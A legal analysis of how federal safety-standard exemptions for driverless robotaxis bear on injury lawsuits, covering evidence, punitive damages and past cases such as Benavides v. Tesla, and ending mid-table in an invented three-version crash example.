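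The judge may still exclude evidence that would mislead the jury or waste its time. In 2016, the Fourth Circuit upheld a judge's refusal to let the maker of a pelvic mesh implant tell the jury about the implant's 510(k) clearance. Clearance was weak evidence of safety, and both sides would have spent a good part of the trial explaining the process. In *Kaiser v. Johnson & Johnson* (2020), the Seventh Circuit also upheld the exclusion of clearance evidence, and held that clearance did not trigger Indiana's presumption for compliant products.

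NHTSA's finding on Zoox concerns safety, so a judge has less reason to exclude it on a claim about the missing pedal. The case for excluding it is much stronger on a claim about software, because jurors who hear that the government found the car as safe as a compliant one may take that as a judgment on its driving. The judge could admit the finding and instruct jurors that it compares only the cars' equipment.

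A permission granted without a safety finding is weaker evidence of safety. In *Albertsons, Inc. v. Kirkingburg* (1999), a disability case, an employer had fired a truck driver with 20/200 vision in one eye and refused to rehire him after he obtained a federal waiver of the vision standard. The United States Supreme Court rejected the lower court's view that the waiver was a government judgment that he could drive safely. It called the waiver program "simply an experiment with safety" because the agency had adopted the vision standard after a considered decision about safety, but was granting waivers to collect data, without evidence that a lower standard would be safe.

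A plaintiff can quote that phrase against a company that relies on a demonstration exemption. It fits the commercial exemption less well, because NHTSA did make a finding for that one. But Baker Donelson reports that the reporting conditions are meant to gather data for a national standard on automated vehicles, so the exemption does look like an experiment as far as the driving itself is concerned.

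Companies will also want to tell the jury that regulators looked at the car and did not object. The Court of Appeals of Oregon's *Kruger v. Weyerhaeuser Co* (1983) limits this argument. A log fell from a truck and struck its driver at a station where drivers removed the chains and straps from their loads. State rules allowed a protective barricade there if the safety agency had approved it. Weyerhaeuser won at trial after showing the jury a letter stating that inspectors had issued no citations over ten years. The appeals court ordered a new trial because approval required a formal decision that the alternative was as safe as following the rule, and the absence of citations did not prove that the agency had made one.

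The exemption NHTSA granted Zoox is a formal decision of that kind. The agency closed its investigation into Zoox's earlier vehicles without deciding whether they complied, so the closure is not such a decision. Tesla likewise cannot use the months NHTSA has gone without ruling on the Cybercab as proof that the car is lawful.

Some courts exclude even evidence of actual compliance with federal rules if Congress wanted to keep those rules out of injury suits. In the Sixth Circuit's *Minichello v. U.S. Industries, Inc.* (1985), a Ford toolmaker won a new trial because the jury had heard that the product did not violate federal workplace standards, which Congress had not intended to affect civil liability. But in *Jimenez v. Gulf & Western* (1984, text at Hall Approved), a Florida appeals court suggested that such standards might be some evidence of industry custom, perhaps weak, if the judge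 gave the jury a limiting instruction. The vehicle statute preserves liability without barring federal standards as evidence, so *Minichello* should not keep out the July 2026 finding. *Minichello* gives the cyclist a better argument for excluding the 2025 letter, in which NHTSA disclaimed any effect on other laws.

The exemption may help the company most on punitive damages, which usually require proof that it consciously disregarded a serious danger. Conscious disregard is hard to prove over a missing pedal if the company described the design to NHTSA, answered the agency's questions and waited for permission. Under section 12-689 of Arizona's code, a manufacturer generally owes no punitive damages for a product it designed and sold according to the terms of a government agency's approval, license or similar determination. The protection does not cover a company that intentionally withheld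 required information from the agency.

In a case about software, the company's good faith depends on what it knew about that software. If engineers had reported that the software misjudged bicycles at dusk and managers kept the evening service running, an exemption finding about brake pedals does not show good faith. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the jury awarded punitive damages even though Tesla had certified that its car met federal safety standards.

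The trucking company J.B. Hunt Transport did not assume that a federal waiver would protect it from liability. When the Federal Highway Administration planned more vision waivers for truck drivers, the company asked for the right to refuse those drivers or for a "hold harmless" agreement covering their crashes, according to Truckinginfo's *FHWA Grants Vision Waivers*. The agency replied that carriers could already set stricter hiring standards than the federal ones.

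### The cyclist's evidence

The exemption application is the company's own statement, so the hearsay rule does not keep it out when the cyclist offers it as evidence. The public file on the Zoox grant, which NHTSA lists in the Federal Register, includes Zoox's petition, its answers to the agency's questions, an owner's manual and an emergency response guide. If one of these documents describes a weakness in the sensors, the company cannot easily claim later that it did not know. NHTSA redacted the published application where Zoox had asked for confidential treatment, so the cyclist's lawyer has to request those passages from Zoox during the lawsuit, usually under an order to keep them secret.

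Applying for an exemption is not an admission that the car is dangerous. On the ground that Zoox used, the company had to argue that its car was safe, and a judge should stop a lawyer from telling jurors that Zoox asked for permission to be unsafe. A hardship application is more useful to a plaintiff because the company has to show what compliance would cost, which in a risk-benefit case is the cost of the precaution it left out.

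The waived standard can also serve as evidence of a safer alternative design. Nearly every car on the road has a brake pedal, so the company cannot say that one is technically impossible. The standard can be relevant even if it does not bind the company. In *Green v. Sanitary Scale* (1969), in the text at Counsel Stack, a federal judge in Pennsylvania let a jury consider workplace rules addressed to employers in deciding whether a meat grinder's manufacturer had been careless. The company will reply that, unlike that manufacturer, it had an agency's permission to leave out the safeguard.

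Besides feasibility, the Texas definition given to the *Milburn* jury requires that the alternative design would probably have prevented the injury or significantly reduced the risk of it, without substantially impairing the product's usefulness. A brake pedal would have helped the cyclist only if someone in the car would have seen the danger and pressed it in time. If the car was empty or the passenger was asleep, the missing pedal did not cause the injury, regardless of what NHTSA decided about it. Earlier braking by the software is usually the better alternative design, and it also carries less risk of preemption.

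Incident reports can help a plaintiff more than either the application or the standard, because they show what went wrong before the crash and when the company knew about it. Milburn's case was weaker because there was no record of earlier injuries or complaints. An exempt company has to create such a record for NHTSA. If its reports show several late stops for bicycles in the months before the crash, they are evidence that it knew of the problem. In Texas, they could also show that later data had made an agency's judgment out of date.

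Judges generally admit earlier incidents only if they are substantially similar to the one in the lawsuit. For example, hard braking for a ball in the road proves little about how the car handles cyclists at night. The 2025 letter also required reports of events in which the Zoox car did nothing wrong, such as another driver hitting it, so the total number of reports may mislead a jury.

The same letter required Zoox to describe the steps it expected to take to prevent similar events. Evidence rules normally stop a plaintiff from proving fault by showing that the company fixed a problem after the plaintiff's injury, but they do not exclude evidence that the company proposed a fix before the injury and never made it. If a company promised better bicycle detection in a March report and had not delivered it by the time of a crash in June, that report could be the most damaging document in the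 lawsuit. For trucks, section 504(f) of title 49 bars plaintiffs in damages suits from using accident reports that federal law requires motor carriers to file. That rule should not apply to a four-seat robotaxi, which is too small to count as a commercial vehicle under the federal truck-safety law.

The exemption label is weak evidence for either side. It shows that the company knew its car did not meet some standards, which nobody disputes. The company may argue that passengers who read it accepted the risk, but the notice in the 2025 letter had to mention only that an exemption existed, so it told passengers little about the risk they were supposedly accepting. The cyclist never chose to ride in the car and had no chance to read the label before the crash. A judge could reasonably exclude the label if a lawyer wanted to use it only to alarm the jury.

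### Breach of a condition

The exemption helps the cyclist most if the car was violating one of the exemption's conditions. Suppose NHTSA forbade driving in heavy rain, and the car hit the cyclist in heavy rain. The condition exists to prevent crashes in weather that the car may handle badly, and it protects cyclists, among others. If a court treats the condition like a safety regulation, violating it is negligence per se.

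Some courts may hesitate to apply negligence per se, because it normally rests on a public rule that applies to everyone, and a condition binds one company. *Chambers v. Osteonics*, the hip-implant case, supports the cyclist, since the court let a patient sue over broken promises about one maker's experimental device. Even if the judge refuses to apply negligence per se, the jury can treat the condition as evidence of what a careful company would have done, because a regulator had set the limit for this car and the company knew it.

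A more ambitious argument is that a company that breaks a condition of its exemption loses the exemption. The car would then be illegal because it has no brake pedal, and in Florida it might be presumed defective. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, takes this approach with its variances, which let an employer use a different method of protection. An employer that violates a variance's conditions must meet the original standard. Section 30113 has no similar provision, and NHTSA reserved the power to modify, suspend or revoke Zoox's authorization. A court would probably conclude that the exemption lasts until the agency acts, and the plaintiff would still have to prove that the missing pedal caused the injury.

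Causation is the main limit on all these claims. A cyclist hit by a car that should not have been out in the rain must show more than that the crash would not have happened if the car had stayed in the garage. In *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough* (1899), a tree fell on a Pennsylvania streetcar that was exceeding the speed limit. The borough argued that at a lawful speed the car would not have been under the tree. The court rejected that argument because the speed had only put the car there at that moment and had not caused the tree to fall. The cyclist similarly has to connect the crash to the rain, for instance by showing that water on a sensor delayed detection or that the wet road lengthened the stop. If the software would have made the same mistake on a dry evening, the breach adds little to the claim.

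Breaching a paperwork condition usually has no causal connection to the injury. New York's highest court held in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926) that practicing medicine without a license did not itself show that a chiropractor had treated a patient carelessly, because the lack of a license had not caused the injury. Likewise, a late monthly report would not have caused a crash unless NHTSA would have stopped the service had it received the report on time. A condition can also protect someone other than the plaintiff. NHTSA barred unaccompanied young children from Zoox's cars, but a cyclist hit by one of those cars would not help their case by proving that such a child was on board.

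A Texas statute limits evidence of regulatory violations in lawsuits over commercial-vehicle collisions. Section 72.053, reproduced in Public.Law's *Failure to Comply with Regulations or Standards*, defines "regulation or standard" to include a government agency's order, so a condition that NHTSA attaches to an exemption probably counts. When the court splits the trial into two phases, leaving punitive damages for the second, the jury can hear about a violation in the first phase only if the evidence tends to prove that it was a proximate cause of the injury.

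The wording of the condition may excuse the company too. In the 2025 letter, NHTSA let the vehicles depart temporarily from the route and weather limits when necessary to react safely to sudden and unexpected conditions. A car caught in an unforecast downpour does not break the weather condition if it is pulling over, but it does if it keeps accepting fares. The cyclist's lawyer therefore needs the trip log and the weather record as well as the text of the condition.

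## Lawsuits over early automated driving crashes

No court appears to have ruled on an injury claim involving an automated vehicle that NHTSA had exempted from a safety standard. Most vehicles in the lawsuits so far were ordinary production cars with added software and sensors, and they kept their steering wheels and pedals. The suits still matter to the cyclist because they mainly concern how the cars drove, which an exemption like Zoox's leaves to state law.

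The cases differ in how much the human was supposed to do. On the scale of the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), a Level 2 system steers and controls speed while a human supervises it constantly. A Level 4 system does all the driving within set conditions and needs nobody to take over. Tesla's Autopilot is Level 2. Waymo and Zoox run Level 4 services, and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise did until 2023.

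### Test cars with a backup driver

In December 2017, Oscar Nilsson was riding a motorcycle in San Francisco behind a Chevrolet Bolt that Cruise was testing with a backup driver. The Bolt began to change lanes, and Nilsson moved up beside it. The car then returned to its original lane, and the two collided. Nilsson sued General Motors in January 2018 only for negligence, treating the car much like a careless motorist. In its answer, GM admitted that the Bolt had to use reasonable care but denied that it had failed to do so. The parties settled within months on confidential terms.

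GM's concession does not bind anyone else, but Nilsson's complaint is a good model for the cyclist. An exemption from the brake pedal requirement would have done little to help GM's defense, because whether a car has a brake pedal has no bearing on whether it changed lanes safely.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks. Uber also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving. The backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone.

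Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter less than two weeks after the crash. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. No federal standard required automatic emergency braking in 2018, so Uber did not violate one by switching it off. A jury could still have found that negligent, but the case settled before either side had to argue the question.

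### Cruise, Waymo and Zoox

In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Chevrolet Bolt operated by Cruise. The Bolt struck her and stopped, then pulled toward the curb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The press reported in 2024 that she had settled with Cruise for between $8 million and $12 million.

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The company agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in September 2024 and a $500,000 criminal fine that November, when it admitted filing a false report. It also paid $112,500 to California's utilities regulator. A company with a safety-standard exemption that misreported a crash would probably also breach the terms of its exemption, since Zoox's 2025 exemption letter required prompt crash reports with video of the whole event. That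 breach would not help the victim prove causation, because the false report would come after the injury.

In 2022, GM asked NHTSA to exempt the Origin, a Cruise vehicle with no manual controls, from safety standards, but it dropped the project in 2024 before the agency had decided. If NHTSA had granted the exemption, the first lawsuit over an exempt robotaxi might have involved Cruise.

Waymo's cars have the usual controls and need no exemption. Jenifer Hanki, a cyclist, sued the company in 2025 over a 2024 crash in San Francisco. She said that a passenger had opened the door of a stopped Waymo into her path, and that the car's system for warning passengers about approaching cyclists had failed. No federal safety standard requires such a warning. Waymo's recalls may be more useful to future plaintiffs. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026)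 reports that the company recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway service after some drove through construction zones at speed.

Zoox recalled its software after two collisions in spring 2025, one with a car in Las Vegas and one with a scooter rider in San Francisco. Both happened before NHTSA granted the demonstration exemption in August, while Zoox was relying on its own certification that its vehicles met federal standards. A lawsuit over either collision would therefore test Zoox's interpretation of those standards, and the exemption would matter little. Neither Waymo nor Zoox appears to have faced a jury verdict over a robotaxi injury.

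### Tesla's cases before 2025

Walter Huang died in March 2018 when his Model X, with Autopilot engaged, steered into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. His family sued Tesla, and also sued the state because its highway department, Caltrans, had not repaired the barrier's crash cushion after an earlier collision. Phone records suggested that Huang had a game open.

The parties disputed causation. In *Plaintiffs' Supplemental Motion in Limine No. 3*, available on Trellis, Huang's family cited an earlier court order in seeking to stop Caltrans's expert from suggesting that a second impact, with a Mazda, would have killed Huang even if the crash cushion had worked. Tesla settled in April 2024, just before trial, and kept the amount confidential.

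Tesla won the two Autopilot cases that reached California juries in 2023. In April, a Los Angeles jury awarded nothing to Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a curb on a city street. Jurors said afterwards that Tesla had warned drivers clearly enough that the car could not drive itself.

The second case concerned a Model 3 that left a highway east of Los Angeles and hit a tree. Clyde & Co's *Latest Verdict Against Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Will Embolden Plaintiffs with Similar Claims* (2025) reports that the crash killed the driver, Micah Lee, and severely injured two passengers, one of them an eight-year-old boy, and that the suit sought $400 million. The jury found by a vote of nine to three that the car had no manufacturing defect. Tesla had argued that Lee had been drinking and that Autopilot might not have been on.

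Neither verdict is of much use to an exempt company, because both juries could blame a driver who was supposed to be watching the road, and a Zoox car has no driver.

### Benavides v. Tesla: the crash and the claims

George McGee was driving his 2019 Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, on the evening of April 25, 2019, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot was limited to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

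Judge Beth Bloom, who heard the case in a federal trial court in southern Florida, set out the evidence in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but sounded no alarm and never braked. Tesla's manual told owners to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let them turn it on elsewhere. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", which shut Autopilot off for inattention. He often restored it by pulling over and shifting into park, then into drive.

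Some evidence also favored Tesla. McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He testified that he knew he was responsible for the car, and the plaintiffs' expert accepted that McGee could have crashed without Autopilot.

The plaintiffs sued for design defect, failure to warn, manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation. Judge Bloom dismissed the last two. The misrepresentation claim failed because neither victim had relied on anything Tesla said about Autopilot, and most bystanders who sue a robotaxi company over its advertising will have the same problem. The design claim had three parts:

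- Tesla did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, a restriction known as geofencing.
- It checked for hands on the wheel but did not use a camera to check that the driver was watching the road.
- It designed the automatic braking to respond only to vehicles ahead in the same lane.

No federal safety standard covered these features. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued instead that it had followed industry practice. SAE guidance left the driver to decide where to use a Level 2 system, and NHTSA had endorsed SAE's standards. Tesla said that more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019 and that only one, a hands-free Cadillac, had geofencing. NHTSA's tests at the time treated a collision warning for a vehicle outside the lane as a mistake.

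The last point was a strong argument for Tesla on braking, because a car that brakes for objects beside the road will also brake for things that are not there, and the car behind may hit it. It did not rebut the geofencing claim, because Cadillac had shown that geofencing was possible and Tesla already told drivers in its manual which roads to avoid.

In its motion, Tesla cited section 768.1257 of the Florida Statutes, under which a jury judges a design by the state of the art when the manufacturer made the product. It did not cite the neighboring section's presumption for products that comply with government rules. That makes sense, because the presumption requires a government rule designed to prevent the harm, and there was none. An exempt company defending its driving software in Florida would probably also have to rely on the state-of-the-art section.

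### What the jury heard about regulators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot regulate, had examined a fatal 2016 Autopilot crash. It recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The other five replied, but Tesla, according to the plaintiffs, did not. This was some of the plaintiffs' best evidence that Tesla knew of the danger, and Judge Bloom cited it when she let them seek punitive damages.

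The jury never heard the NTSB's conclusions. A federal statute, 49 U.S.C. § 1154(b), keeps the Board's accident reports out of civil suits for damages. According to Midpage (2025), a case-law database, a pretrial ruling admitted only the factual reports by NTSB investigators. The same ruling allowed evidence of three earlier crashes, which the court's *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (2025) calls Brown, Kanagawa Japan and Banner. It allowed eighteen other accidents only as a list that Tesla had admitted to, without details, according to Midpage.

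No such statute protects NHTSA's findings. Years after the crash, the agency described a mismatch between Autopilot's weak checks on driver attention and how freely drivers could use it, and Tesla recalled the system in December 2023. Tesla objected that an opinion issued five years after the crash could not show that the car was defective in 2019.

A cyclist suing Zoox can therefore expect to use NHTSA's findings and what Zoox told the agency, but not an NTSB report on the crash, even if it supports the claim. The cyclist's lawyer can still use the NTSB investigators' factual material and hire an expert to draw the same conclusions from it.

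Tesla also asked the judge to tell jurors that compliance with industry standards rules out punitive damages, but she declined. She had written in her pretrial order that a reasonable jury could find reckless disregard for life, because Tesla had been warned and could have restricted Autopilot but chose not to.

Some of what jurors heard may hurt the plaintiffs on appeal. Judge Bloom eventually ruled that Tesla's handling of the crash data and its marketing had no bearing on punitive damages. Tesla complains that the plaintiffs had by then spent much of the trial on both subjects, including Elon Musk's predictions about self-driving.

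### The damages

On August 1, 2025, the jury valued the harm at $129 million: $70 million for Angulo, $35 million for Benavides Leon's mother and $24 million for her father. It put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. Florida makes a defendant pay only its own share of compensatory damages, so Tesla's share was $42.57 million. The plaintiffs had sued McGee separately and settled, as Fortune (2025) reported during the trial.

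The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total to $242.57 million. Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages "awarded to each claimant entitled thereto", with exceptions that the plaintiffs gave up. Tesla and the plaintiffs disagree about whether to multiply the full $129 million in compensatory damages or only Tesla's share of it. Using the full amount would set the cap at $387 million, well above the punitive award, while using Tesla's share would set it at $127.71 million, more than $72 million below the award.

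Judge Bloom based the cap on punitive damages on the full compensatory award, before the deduction for fault. Tesla relies on *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds* (2023), in which the Florida Supreme Court compared a punitive award with the smoker's damages after that deduction. Tesla concedes that *Coates* did not expressly decide how the cap works, but it has the stronger argument. On the judge's reading, a company 1 percent at fault could owe punitive damages 300 times its share of the loss.

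Tesla also argues that the Constitution's due process clause limits punitive damages here to the amount of the compensatory award. The Supreme Court has suggested that limit for cases where compensation is already substantial but has not made it a fixed rule. However, the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) notes that the award is tiny next to Tesla's market value of about $1 trillion.

| Possible result on appeal | Compensatory | Punitive | Tesla pays |
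|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| Cap applies to Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Punitive award limited to compensatory award | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.57 million | None | $42.57 million |
| Judgment for Tesla | None | None | Nothing |

Tesla has also asked for a smaller compensatory award, arguing that the jury gave both families more than they requested. It proposed a maximum of $69 million, which would make its share about $23 million.

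### The appeal

Judge Bloom rejected Tesla's motion in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the case as pending in August. Tesla's supporters filed their briefs only in July, so a decision before the end of the year would be unusually quick.

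Florida's attorney general filed one of those briefs, and Alabama and Georgia joined it. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the states want the court to throw out the verdict or at least apply the cap to Tesla's share. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict punishes Tesla for adding one safety feature without adding several more, and that a carmaker could have avoided liability by offering no driver assistance at all. That worry is reasonable, but the plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had made this driver less careful, an issue that a car without it would not have raised.

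The argument most relevant to exemptions is about punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, wants the Eleventh Circuit to hold that Florida law forbids punitive damages when a manufacturer met industry standards. It relies mainly on *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a state appeals court refused to let a widow seek punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash because the evidence showed that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and met all industry and regulatory standards (quoted in WUWF, 2025). Judge Bloom distinguished *Banner* because the plaintiffs in her case had evidence of what Tesla knew and could have fixed. The foundation replies that the difference is smaller than the judge thought, because the widow made her request after the parties had finished exchanging evidence.

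If the foundation wins, an exempt company will say that it deserves at least as much protection as Tesla, because a federal agency examined its vehicle before allowing it on the road. The cyclist would answer that Tesla's standards covered the features in dispute, whereas NHTSA's finding on Zoox covered equipment, not driving. That answer is sound for a claim about software but much weaker for a claim about a missing pedal.

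### Why there are so few rulings

Most of these cases end before a judge has to decide a difficult question. Fortune noted that courts often dismiss crash suits against Tesla or Tesla settles them. A settlement produces no ruling, and the amount is usually not published. Tesla turned down an offer to settle *Benavides* for $60 million before the trial, and few defendants will want to do the same. It has settled other cases since, including one in mid-2026 over a deadly crash involving Full Self-Driving, its more advanced driver-assistance system.

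A verdict does not bind other courts. Only an appeal can produce a precedent, and appeals take years. The *Benavides* jury reached its verdict more than six years after the crash, and the appeal is still undecided. Even an Eleventh Circuit ruling on Florida law in that appeal would not bind Florida's state courts.

Exempt vehicles have had very little time to lead to lawsuits. Nuro's delivery vehicles were few and slow, Zoox's demonstration fleet was initially limited to 50, and Zoox's commercial exemption dates only from July 31, 2026. California, Nevada and Texas generally give an injured person two years to sue, so someone hurt by a Zoox car in autumn 2026 could wait until autumn 2028 to file. Serious injuries may also be rare. In a 2024 study of 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re counted two bodily injury claims, compared with about 26 they would expect from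 human drivers.

Arbitration keeps some of the remaining cases out of court. Waymo's terms require riders to arbitrate, according to the National Association of Consumer Advocates, and a rider who books a Waymo through Uber may also face Uber's arbitration clause. In a letter, the group objects that in arbitration the rules of evidence and discovery do not apply, the proceedings are secret and the losing side can seldom appeal. An arbitrator could decide that NHTSA's exemption blocks a rider's claim without the public or later judges learning of the decision.

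Arbitration clauses can bind people who never meant to accept them. In *McGinty v. Zheng* (2024), a New Jersey appeals court sent a couple's claim over a serious Uber crash to arbitration. They said their daughter had clicked "agree" while ordering food on her mother's phone. A robotaxi passenger riding on a friend's booking has a better chance of staying in court, depending on the terms and the state. In 2002, Congress barred car manufacturers from forcing their dealers into arbitration unless the dealers agree to it after the dispute arises.

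The clauses do not bind pedestrians or cyclists who have no account with the company, so the first ruling on an exempt robotaxi is more likely to come in a suit by someone outside the car.

### What decided the outcomes

| Case | Automation | Main claims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nilsson v. GM* | Level 4 test car, backup driver | Negligence | Confidential settlement, 2018 |
| Uber, Tempe | Level 4 test car, backup driver | Settled before a suit | Confidential settlement, 2018 |
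| *Huang v. Tesla* | Level 2 | Defect and negligence | Confidential settlement, 2024 |
| Hsu and Lee trials | Level 2 | Defect, among others | Tesla won both, 2023 |
| Cruise, San Francisco | Level 4, no driver | Settled | Reported $8–12 million |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Level 2 | Design defect, failure to warn | $242.57 million verdict, on appeal |
| *Hanki v. Waymo* | Level 4, no driver | Negligence, among others | No verdict reported |

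None of these outcomes depended on preemption. In its post-trial motion in *Benavides*, Tesla challenged the verdict on almost every other ground, from the experts to the size of the award, but did not argue that federal law blocked the claims. That argument would have been weak, because NHTSA had set no standard for where a driver could use Autopilot or how the car should monitor the driver, and the lack of a federal standard does not ordinarily displace state law. The Chamber came closest in its brief, arguing that engineers and safety regulators should oversee design choices, but that is a policy argument, and the regulators had not made a binding choice.

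The juries' decisions depended mainly on how they judged the human driver. Tesla won in 2023 by persuading jurors that the driver was at fault or that the car had worked as designed. In *Benavides*, it persuaded the jury that McGee was two-thirds to blame, which reduced its compensatory damages by more than $86 million. The jury still found against Tesla, based on evidence that the company had known for years how drivers misused Autopilot and had not used the available means to stop them.

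An exempt robotaxi company cannot shift blame to a driver in its own car, but it can still blame a cyclist or another motorist, as Cruise could have blamed the driver who first hit the pedestrian. If a jury put all the fault for injuries like those in *Benavides* on the company, it would owe the full $129 million before any punitive damages. An exemption does not change how a jury divides fault, but the records its conditions require will show what the company knew about its software. In *Benavides*, that kind of evidence led to $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

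## One robotaxi crash worked through in three versions

No court has ruled on an injury caused by an exempt robotaxi, so this section uses an invented case. The company, the crash and every figure are assumptions, not estimates about Zoox or any other real company.

Pellam, the imaginary company, runs four-seat robotaxis with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA has exempted them under section 30113 on the ground of equal overall safety. The exemption covers the requirements for a brake pedal, mirrors and frontal airbags at the two front seats, which have a padded panel in front of them instead of airbags. An Operational Authorization forbids driving in heavy rain.

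One night in October, a Pellam car is travelling at 30 miles per hour when a pedestrian steps into the road between crossings. The pedestrian suffers a brain injury in the crash. The jury values the harm at $10 million and finds the pedestrian 20 percent at fault. State law reduces damages by that share, and the state has no statutory presumption that compliant or approved products are safe.

At 30 miles per hour the car covers 44 feet every second. If it takes half a second to react and then brakes at 0.7 g (seven-tenths of the acceleration of gravity), it travels 22 feet before the brakes act and 43 feet afterwards. It therefore needs 65 feet to stop on a dry road.

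### Version A: the software misses the pedestrian

The road is dry. The sensors have a clear view of the pedestrian from 150 feet, more than twice the stopping distance, but the software never recognises a person and the car does not brake.

No federal standard covers this failure, so NHTSA had nothing to waive. Pellam may try to turn the case into one about the missing brake pedal. To avoid helping Pellam do that, the pedestrian's expert should propose only earlier detection as the alternative design. Preemption is then a small risk, and we assume a 90 percent chance that the claim survives it.

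The equal-safety finding compares equipment, so it proves little for Pellam here, and the judge may tell the jury so. The application is more useful to the pedestrian. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), NHTSA expects applicants to describe the vehicle's perception capabilities, its competence in emergencies and how much its software has been tested. If Pellam wrote that its cars detect pedestrians at night from 150 feet, the jury can compare that statement with the crash. Baker Donelson reports that Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software releases. If Pellam were under a similar condition, the lawyer could check whether an update shortly before October had changed how the cars detect people.

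The pedestrian is 20 percent at fault for crossing where drivers would not expect it. With no driver to share the fault, Pellam bears the other 80 percent. The pedestrian is assumed to have an even chance of winning at trial, because the jury could still decide that the software was reasonably good and the failure was rare.

### Version B: a passenger hits the panel

This time the software detects the pedestrian at the last moment, and the car swerves into a parked truck. The pedestrian is unhurt, but an unbelted front-seat passenger hits her head on the padded panel. She claims that the car should have had an airbag there.

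Her claim concerns a part of FMVSS 208 (occupant crash protection) that NHTSA waived for Pellam. That waiver is broader than Zoox's real one. NHTSA's public file for the Zoox grant includes an airbag label, so Zoox's cars presumably have airbags.

Preemption depends on why NHTSA accepted the panel. Suppose it gave two reasons. In crash tests the panel protected a belted passenger as well as an airbag did, and an airbag could injure a passenger who was leaning forward, as people often do when they aren't driving. Pellam will cite *Geier* and argue that this danger gave NHTSA a reason to keep airbags out. The passenger will cite *Williamson* and argue that the crash tests show only that the panel is good enough. In Duke University's (2021) chart of how courts have read section 30103, this dispute belongs under "Not litigated," the label for issues that no court has addressed. Assume a 50 percent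 chance that the claim survives.

If it does, the exemption is stronger evidence for Pellam than in any other version, because NHTSA examined the equipment in dispute. The passenger can answer that the finding was about overall safety, so the agency could have accepted a weaker front seat in return for gains elsewhere. She should also check whether every dummy in the application's crash tests wore a belt. If so, NHTSA never compared the panel with an airbag for someone in her position.

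That argument draws the jury's attention back to her own unfastened belt, which is why she carries 20 percent of the fault. Many states forbid or limit the use of an unfastened belt against an injured person, but the invented state allows it. NHTSA required Zoox's demonstration vehicles to have a belt at every seat and a notice telling riders to fasten it, and Pellam's position is stronger if its cars had the same notice. Pellam may also blame the pedestrian. The arithmetic below assumes that the jury assigns the pedestrian no fault, that the passenger never agreed to arbitration, and that the chance of winning at trial is 40 percent.

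### Version C: the car is out in forbidden rain

Forecasters have been predicting heavy rain since noon, and Pellam keeps taking bookings after the rain starts. The software recognises the pedestrian at 75 feet. On a dry road the car would stop with 10 feet to spare. On the wet road it brakes at 0.4 g, needs 97 feet to stop, and hits the pedestrian at about 16 miles per hour.

The pedestrian claims that Pellam should not have had the car on the road in that weather. The claim is based on the rain condition in the Operational Authorization, so the pedestrian is asking only for what NHTSA had already required. The assumed chance that the claim survives preemption is 95 percent.

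Here the exemption helps the pedestrian, since the breach is at least evidence of negligence. Pellam can't easily claim that nobody foresaw the problem. In its comment on the Zoox application, the transport unions' federation TTD urged NHTSA to require advance approval for any change to the conditions in which the cars operate. Pellam could also have asked for permission to make the change. In the 2025 demonstration letter, NHTSA told Zoox to allow at least 45 days for a decision on a change to its operating conditions. Pellam can't call the storm an unexpected emergency either, since forecasters had announced it at noon.

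Monthly reports could make things worse for Pellam. Zoox had to report the weather, the vehicle's speed and the software version for each event, including any braking harder than 0.5 g. If Pellam's reports describe earlier hard stops in heavy rain, its managers had been breaking the condition for some time and probably knew it.

The pedestrian must still show that the rain was a cause of the injury, and can do so with the stopping distances, because the same car, with the same warning, would have stopped in time on a dry road. The pedestrian is 20 percent at fault for stepping out at night in poor visibility. Pellam is responsible for its remote assistant, an employee who could have ordered the car to pull over. The pedestrian's assumed chance of winning at trial is 70 percent.

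### What each claim is worth

The expected recovery is the average result if the same case ran many times:

expected recovery = damages × (1 − injured person's fault) × chance of surviving preemption × chance of winning at trial

The trial chance applies only to claims that reach trial. In all three versions, the first two terms give $10 million × 0.8 = $8 million, the most the injured person can collect.

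| Version | Survives preemption | Wins at trial | Overall chance | Expected recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: software missed the pedestrian | 90% | 50% | 45% | $3.6 million |
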